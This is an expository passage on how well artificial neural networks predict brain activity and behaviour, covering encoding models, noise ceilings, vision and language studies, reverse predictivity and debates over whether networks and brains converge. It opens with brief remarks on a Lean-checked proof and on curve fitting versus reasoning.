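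The new proof also comes in Lean. A Lean proof guarantees only its formal statement, so that statement has to express the intended problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof independently, had it accepted by three proof checkers, and unfolded the definitions to confirm that they express the Hilbert-space problem. Two papers from 2023, one of them by Enflo, had claimed the opposite answer for Hilbert spaces, so Claude was evidently not interpolating between published answers in any simple sense.

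A fitted function can do this partly because a language model applies it repeatedly. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can write down intermediate results and use them later. One step of long multiplication is a simple function from the digits on the page to the next digit. A network that has fitted that function well can multiply numbers far longer than any in its training data, as long as it keeps track of where it is in the calculation. Learning each step by curve fitting therefore places no obvious limit on what a long series of steps can compute.

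Pearl's barometer argument still stands, because it concerns what can be inferred from passive records alone. It doesn't cover a system that can run experiments or one trained on text in which people explain how barometers work. Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that language models learn from writers who already have causal knowledge.

Chollet still distinguishes fitting from reasoning, but he has changed where he draws the boundary. When OpenAI's o3 model did well in December 2024 on a puzzle test he had designed to resist memorisation, he attributed its success to a search through possible solutions while answering, guided by a fitted network. That is a reasonable description of a model that proposes proofs for Lean to check. The fitted network still does the harder part of the work, because almost every sequence of steps the search could try would fail, and the network has to pick out those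 worth trying.

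## How well networks predict brain activity and behaviour

Neural networks trained without any brain data are the best available predictors of how some parts of the cortex will respond to a new picture or sentence. Researchers use a standard procedure to measure this kind of resemblance, which is a similarity between representations.

### Encoding models and noise ceilings

An encoding model is a simple, usually linear map from a network's internal activity to recorded brain activity. Researchers build one in four steps.

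1. They show a set of pictures to an animal or a person and record the response to each, for example a neuron's firing rate between 70 and 170 ms after the picture appears.
2. They run the same pictures through the network and save the activity of every unit in one layer. The network's own weights do not change.
3. Using most of the pictures, they find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the unit activities as close as possible to the neuron's responses.
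4. They use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining pictures, and correlate the predictions with what the neuron did.

Step 3 usually means minimising

Σ_i ( r_i − w·a_i − b )² + λ|w|²

where r_i is the neuron's response to picture i, a_i is the list of unit activities for that picture, and w and b are the weights and constant to be found. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a layer with more units than there are pictures could reproduce the responses in step 3 exactly, noise included, and then predict badly in step 4.

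A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the recorded responses at less than 1. The correlation they would reach is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers show each picture many times, average the responses separately over two halves of the showings, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is 0.47, the average over all the showings is less noisy, and a standard correction puts its reliability at 2 × 0.47 / (1 + 0.47) = 0.64, which is the correlation expected between two equally noisy averages of this kind. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so their correlation with the average would be higher, at √0.64 = 0.8.

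If a model's raw correlation is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.8, its score is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. Squaring the score gives the share of the explainable variance that the model explains, which here is 39 per cent. Papers use both measures, so "0.63" and "39 per cent" can describe the same result. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) reports a raw correlation of 0.56 for 355 neurons in the primary visual cortex, against a maximum of 0.851, which gives a score of 0.66, or 43 per cent.

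The ceiling varies between recordings. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses data from two macaques that saw the same 22,248 pictures. Their median ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83, so a raw correlation of 0.5, divided by the ceiling, would give a score of 0.70 for the first monkey and 0.60 for the second.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the layer's units predicts the neuron's response well, though no single unit has to respond like the neuron. For example, if one unit computes x + y and another computes x − y, half their sum gives the response of a neuron that computes x, although neither unit resembles that neuron. The layer can also contain a unit that computes something no neuron responds to, because the map can give that unit a weight of zero without lowering the score.

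### Vision

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues at MIT compared many networks with recordings from macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, and inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage that supports object recognition. The better a network was at sorting objects into categories, the better it predicted IT responses, although none of the networks had been fitted to neural data. The top layer of the best network explained about half of the explainable variance in IT, and a middle layer best matched V4.

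Brain-Score turned this method into a public ranking. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a network's overall score as the mean of four scores, for V4, IT, behaviour and the timing of neural responses. The V4 and IT scores used recordings from monkeys that passively viewed 2,560 images for 100 ms each. Each image showed an object pasted at random onto a natural background. The score for each area was the median correlation over its recording sites, 88 in V4 and 168 in IT.

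Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found that networks explained about 50 per cent of the variance at the start of the IT response, but less than 20 per cent between 150 and 200 ms after the picture appeared. For many difficult pictures, the correct answer could be decoded from IT only in that later period. The networks passed signals forward once, whereas the cortex has recurrent connections that continue to process the image.

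The match between successive layers and successive brain areas is also open to challenge. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, reasoned that if a layer corresponds to a brain area, a network should still recognise the object when the area's activity replaces the layer's. They found that activity from every visual area they tried, including the early ones, worked best when it replaced a late layer's. The early areas evidently carry information about object categories, perhaps because later areas send it back to them. The correspondence is weaker still for learning signals. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) extends encoding models to the gradients that backpropagation computes, and reports that they do not follow the cortical hierarchy.

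Experimenters have also used networks to change what neurons do, which is a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs. In 2019 the MIT group used a network to design pictures for particular V4 neurons. According to MIT News, the pictures made these neurons about 40 per cent more active on average than natural images did. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) uses networks with units arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex to choose where to electrically stimulate high-level visual areas, and tests the choices in two macaques. Martin Schrimpf, who builds models for this kind of control, told Quanta Magazine (*How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*, 2025) that he is aiming for a "digital twin" of the brain.

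Networks can also predict some effects of learning on the brain. MIT describes how Lynn Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kohitij Kar compared animals with an artificial network as both learned to identify new objects. In York University's *Learning to identify new objects reshapes parts of the brain* (2026), Kar said that learning did not drastically reconfigure the visual brain. It slightly changed how the brain represents objects, making the important distinctions easier to read out, and the networks predicted these changes. This is impressive because an encoding model fitted before learning has no information about what learning will do.

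### Language

In 2021 Schrimpf, Ev Fedorenko and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings, two from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The best transformers explained nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, but performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. The team suggested that the brain's language system is also built for prediction. However, they gave too little weight to the finding that models with random, untrained weights also scored fairly well.

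Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the three sets in 2024 and traced much of the score to how earlier studies chose their test sentences. Functional MRI signals change slowly, and the sentences came in short passages. If researchers pick test sentences at random, sentence 3 of a passage may be in the test set while sentences 2 and 4 are in the training set. If the responses to 2 and 4 were 1.0 and 1.4, a guess of 1.2 for sentence 3 would usually be close, even with no knowledge of what the sentence means. Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that encoded only closeness in time. With random test sentences, it outperformed the language models and accounted for most of what they explained.

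They then held out whole passages, which removes the shortcut. Sentence length and position accounted for everything the untrained models predicted. For the trained model GPT-2 XL, those two features plus the meanings of individual words, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to, accounted for most of the score in the main set of recordings. Context and sentence structure added a little. In 2025 Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reported that word position and the rate at which words appeared could rival trained models.

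Fedorenko's group has a partial answer. In 2024 Carina Kauf, Fedorenko and colleagues concluded that the match depends mainly on the meanings of the words rather than their order. This agrees with much of the criticism, though a shared representation of word meaning is still a similarity between models and brains. In another 2024 study, Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues fitted an encoding model to responses to 1,000 separate sentences and used it to find new sentences that should raise or lower activity in the language regions. In new participants, activity rose and fell as predicted, with unusual sentences producing the strongest responses. Closeness in time can't explain that result. Together these studies support a real match, but a much smaller one than "nearly 100 per cent" suggested, and that figure is no longer a good reason to think that brains and language models process sentences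 in the same way.

### Networks fitted to recordings or built from wiring

Networks can also learn directly from brain recordings. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained one large network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching videos. A small amount of new data was enough to adapt it to another mouse. It also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, such as moving dots and noise patterns. In a mouse whose wiring had also been mapped, the values the network had learned for each neuron helped to predict the cell's type, features of its dendrites and its connections, although the training had included none of this anatomical information.

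Such networks are often hard to interpret, so Benjamin Cowley and colleagues looked for smaller ones. According to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, they first trained large networks to predict the responses of macaque visual neurons, beating competing models by more than 30 per cent, and then compressed them to about a thousandth of their size. If a few thousand parameters can predict the responses as well as millions, researchers can hope to work out how the network does it.

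Because these networks were fitted to brain data, their success gives little evidence about whether engineers' networks resemble brains without such fitting. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink all released or began large models of this kind in 2026, expecting accuracy to keep rising with more data, as it did for language models.

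In 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues published a network model of the motion-detecting part of the fruit fly's visual system, built without recordings of neural activity. It has 64 types of cell and about 1.5 million connections, taken from the fly's wiring diagram. The diagram does not show how strong a synapse is or how quickly a cell responds. Cells of the same type shared these properties in the model, which left only 734 unknown numbers, and the team set them by training the network to detect motion in videos.

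Each cell in the model stands for an identifiable type of cell in the fly, so the team could compare the two without a fitted map. The model's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The model predicted, for example, which cells respond to light and which to dark, and which prefer one direction of motion. Of the networks here, this one has the best claim to resemble a brain in its parts as well as its representations. But its cells are point neurons, and the method depends on a wiring diagram that nobody has for a monkey or a person.

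### Different networks, the same score

Very different networks often get similar scores, which suggests that the score doesn't measure how closely a network works like a brain. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found that nine network designs all matched the responses of human IT to 62 object images after being trained and fitted to the brain data. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks on a much larger set of human recordings. Convolutional networks and transformers, which process images in different ways, scored almost the same, as did networks trained for different tasks. The images used in training made the most consistent difference.

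Two features that always occur together in photographs can produce this result. If a neuron responds to curved outlines, and the amount of curved outline equals the amount of fur in every photograph, then a model that measures outlines and a model that measures fur both predict the neuron perfectly. Only a picture that separates the two features, such as a furry cube, could show that the fur model is wrong, however many ordinary photographs are tested.

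The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) is an interview with the Columbia neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte about "controversial" stimuli, which are images that a computer optimises so that models disagree about them. People and models both recognise clean handwritten digits almost perfectly, so those images can't show which model best matches human perception. If one model takes an ambiguous shape for a 3 and another takes it for a 7, experimenters can ask people what they see and compare their answers with each model's. In a 2020 study by Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and a colleague, a model that recognises a digit by working out how well it could have generated the image agreed with people better than ordinary classifiers did.

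The other approach is to test how well each model can control a neuron. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes how researchers used models to synthesise sequences of images meant to move a monkey neuron's firing through 11 levels, some far outside its normal range. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, two versions of the ResNet-50 network, one of them trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it, predicted the responses to natural images almost equally well. When the team showed the synthetic images to the same monkey the next day, those from the resistant version controlled the firing precisely, while those from the ordinary version did much worse.

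*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that models which fail to control neurons tend to change fine image detail that has little effect on those neurons. Some of these models can still predict which of another model's images will control the neurons. So a model that controls neurons poorly may have the right features, along with many others whose irrelevance never shows up with natural photographs.

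Networks also predict brain activity less accurately when the kind of image changes. Researchers usually fit and test encoding models on the same kind of image, but *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* tests 38 networks on other kinds. When the images differ greatly, a model may keep only about a fifth of its accuracy, and the ranking of models can change.

### Cues and errors

Researchers also compare the behaviour of networks and people. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and networks classify them. The table gives the share of choices that matched the shape, out of all choices that matched either the shape or the surface.

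| Observer | Choices that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| VGG-16 | 17% |
| ResNet-50, trained on restyled images | 81% |
| ViT-22B (2023) | 87% |

When shown an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, networks trained on ordinary photographs mostly answered "elephant", while people answered "cat". Networks relied more on shape after training on restyled images, which kept each object's shape but replaced its surface with the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture therefore no longer helped them find the label. Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, chose shape over texture 87 per cent of the time without such training. The preference for texture thus depends on the network and its training, and it has largely disappeared in some of the largest networks.

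Comparing which pictures people and networks get wrong is a finer test than comparing their accuracy. If a person and a network are each right on 80 per cent of pictures, by chance they will both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, which is 68 per cent agreement. Geirhos and colleagues subtract this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the largest difference possible, so 84 per cent agreement would score (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In 2020 they found that people agreed with one another well above chance, but that standard networks agreed with people only slightly more than chance. A year later, the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the distorted images in their tests. Larger training sets often brought the networks' errors closer to people's, but a considerable gap remained, and the networks still agreed more with one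 another than with people.

Networks can also treat images as equivalent that look very different to people. A computer can start from noise and adjust an image until a chosen layer of a network responds to it as it does to, say, a photograph of a dog. The network then classifies both images as a dog. Researchers call such images metamers, after colours that look identical but contain different mixtures of light. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues showed that people often cannot recognise metamers made from a network's late layers. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks of neural prediction may miss such discrepancies. Those benchmarks use ordinary pictures, so they don't test how networks respond to synthetic images like metamers.

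Brain recordings made during visual illusions also differ from network activity. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, found that the inferior temporal (IT) cortex encodes an object's position as the animal perceives it, and that current networks don't. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) likewise reports that primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during an illusion, which depends on what the viewer has just seen. A network that processes each picture separately can't be influenced by earlier ones.

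### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model gives irrelevant network units a weight of zero, so it does not show how many there are. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto reversed the procedure, using the recorded neurons to predict each unit of a network. They call this measure reverse predictivity.

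York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten objects, including a bear, a face, a car and a chair, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference report from the same project, describes recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The animals had to tell the objects apart in 45 pairings, and 80 people supplied comparison data. The networks included AlexNet, Inception-v3, a version of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

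*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a preprint, reports that networks which explained about 50 per cent of the variance in IT often contained units that IT could not predict. Between the two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. Since a few hundred recording sites in one monkey's IT were enough to predict the other monkey's neurons, the failure to predict the network's units comes from the units themselves and not from too small a sample of IT.

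The units that IT activity could predict, which Muzellec and Kar call common units, were also better at predicting how people and monkeys behaved. Muzellec told York University that the models "rely on internal components that the brain does not appear to use". That claim goes a little beyond the data, which come from one area. A unit that IT activity can't predict might match activity in V4 or elsewhere, in which case the brain does carry the information at another stage. Kar concludes that models which fail the reverse test aren't good hypotheses about the brain, but he also relies on networks in his study of learning. A network with units that don't match the brain may still be useful if the researcher knows which ones to ignore.

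Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that the usual ways of improving a network, such as enlarging it or optimising it for a single task, raised forward prediction but lowered reverse prediction. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks avoided the decline in reverse prediction.

Changing the training can also shrink the gap. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks without labels and controlled how quickly the variance of their activity falls from one dimension to the next. If the variance of the nth largest dimension falls as 1/n^α, the tenth dimension has a tenth of the variance of the first when α is 1, and a twenty-fifth when α is 1.4. In the group of networks with the steepest fall, IT explained 29 per cent of the variance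 in the networks' units, up from 12 per cent in the ordinary network.

Because forward prediction got worse, Kostousov and colleagues also report a combined score, 2FR/(F + R), where F and R are the forward and reverse percentages. This score falls below the ordinary average when F and R differ. For example, scores of 50 and 12 have an average of 31 but a combined score of only 19. They raised the combined score from about 20 to 31 per cent, partly by discarding dimensions, since the steeper networks had fewer effective ones. It is less clear whether the networks also gained any features of the brain that they had lacked, given that their forward scores fell.

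Most of these comparisons use animals that only look at pictures. For *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques both while they watched passively and while they identified the objects. On average, the 38 networks predicted IT slightly worse during the active task, although the team had expected them to do better because all of them had been built for recognition. The drop was much larger late in the response than early in it. Reverse prediction hardly differed between the two conditions overall.

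### Networks as hypotheses about the brain

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the broadest criticism in a 2022 article, *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They argued that a benchmark score does not test any hypothesis about how vision works, because features occur together in photographs and a model can predict well by relying on the wrong ones. Psychologists avoid this problem by varying one feature at a time, as Geirhos did with shape and texture. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many such experiments on human vision and found that deep networks accounted for almost none of the results.

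DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf, Fedorenko and others replied that a theory of vision must make predictions from actual images, and that networks do this best. If psychological experiments expose failures, they wrote, those experiments should be added to the shared benchmarks so that every model is tested on them. This is a good answer to the charge that benchmarks are too easy, but it doesn't address the objection that a model with a high average score can still fail completely on the one experiment that bears on a particular theory.

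Golan, Kriegeskorte and others replied differently, arguing that deep networks are "not a single hypothesis but a language" in which to state many hypotheses. Adrien Doerig and colleagues had set out the fullest version of this position in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2023). They borrow the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that scientists share core commitments and revise the specific models built around them when experiments contradict those models. The core commitment here is that networks of simple units, trained on tasks, are a good way to express theories of the brain. On this view, showing that ResNet-50 relies more on texture than on shape refutes that model but not the programme.

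A programme protected in this way could survive any result, so Lakatos asked whether researchers keep using it to predict new facts or only explain away its failures. By that test, the pictures that drove V4 neurons, the sentences that excited language regions and the predicted effects of learning count in its favour. The programme has done less well at explaining the rest of the variance in IT. Mineault (2026) observes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that vision scores have stayed at around half for ten years.

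*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses the suspicion that a flexible map between network and brain makes every network look like a good match. It first identifies the kind of map that can turn one animal's responses into another's, then allows only that kind between network and brain. On these data, predictions remained highly accurate under this restriction, and the method distinguished different brain areas while matching the same area across subjects.

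Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, raises a deeper objection that even a perfect prediction score would not answer. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), he compares the new models to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the planets' motion without knowing why they moved. *Trading places*, in The Transmitter, similarly argues that approaches aimed purely at prediction, such as Brain-Score, cannot replace explanation, which requires researchers to measure and manipulate a system's component processes.

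Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton debated the same issue in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, including whether explaining the brain also requires a model of the body. The epicycle comparison fits a model that only predicts well, but researchers can also cut, alter and retrain a network, which they cannot do with a person. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes using AI models much as biologists use fruit flies, and adjusting them to brain recordings to make them better stand-ins. As with flies, researchers would still have to check in a brain what they learned from the stand-in.

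### Do networks and brains converge?

Artificial networks that differ in design and training often end up with similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks approach a single representation of the world behind their data as they grow more capable. In one test, they used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision networks. The highest score was 0.16, so on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance and ten if the representations were the same.

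The data alone could produce this agreement between networks and brains. A picture of a dog on a beach resembles one of a puppy by the sea, and their captions are also alike, because the scenes are similar. A system that represents either pictures or captions well will therefore represent these two scenes similarly, whatever its parts or learning rule.

Doerig and colleagues found in 2025 that large language models can predict how the human brain responds to pictures (AlphaGalileo, 2025). *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared how well vision-only models, language-only models and combinations of the two predicted recordings from four people and six macaques, who all saw the same 1,000 captioned images. The pattern of scores was markedly similar in the two species. Macaques have no language, so the language models' success must come largely from something that captions and visual cortex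 both reflect, most likely the content of the scenes. Their success in predicting human responses therefore doesn't show that language shapes human vision.

Eghbal Hosseini, Fedorenko and colleagues tested more directly whether the representations that networks converge on also resemble the brain's. In 2024 they selected some sentences and pictures that networks represented similarly and others that they represented differently, then fitted encoding models to brain responses to each set. The networks predicted brain responses better for the items on which they agreed. This would be unlikely if each network represented things in its own arbitrary way. The result shows that the features networks share with one another are also shared with the brain, but not whether this is because networks and brains compute in a similar way or because they learn from similar data. Some sentences and pictures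 may have features that any competent system would pick out.

Mineault assembles evidence that networks' scores for predicting the brain don't keep rising as the networks improve, which they should if the networks were converging on the brain's representation. Drew Linsley and colleagues found that once vision networks pass about 70 per cent accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, they explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons and agree less with human judgements. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf found that as training data increase, networks' behaviour keeps becoming more like people's, but their match to neurons levels off. These results count against convergence on the whole of the brain's representation, but networks could still be converging on part of it.

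Mineault suggests that such a part exists. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner reported in 2025 that networks with different designs and starting weights share a small number of dimensions with one another and with the human brain. This seems to conflict with the many units that Muzellec and Kar could not predict, but both results can hold if the shared dimensions carry most of the variance. Suppose a network has ten shared dimensions that each carry 8 per cent of the variance, and 200 dimensions of its own that each carry 0.1 per cent. The network would be 80 per cent shared if its dimensions were weighted by variance, but only about 5 per cent shared if they were counted equally.
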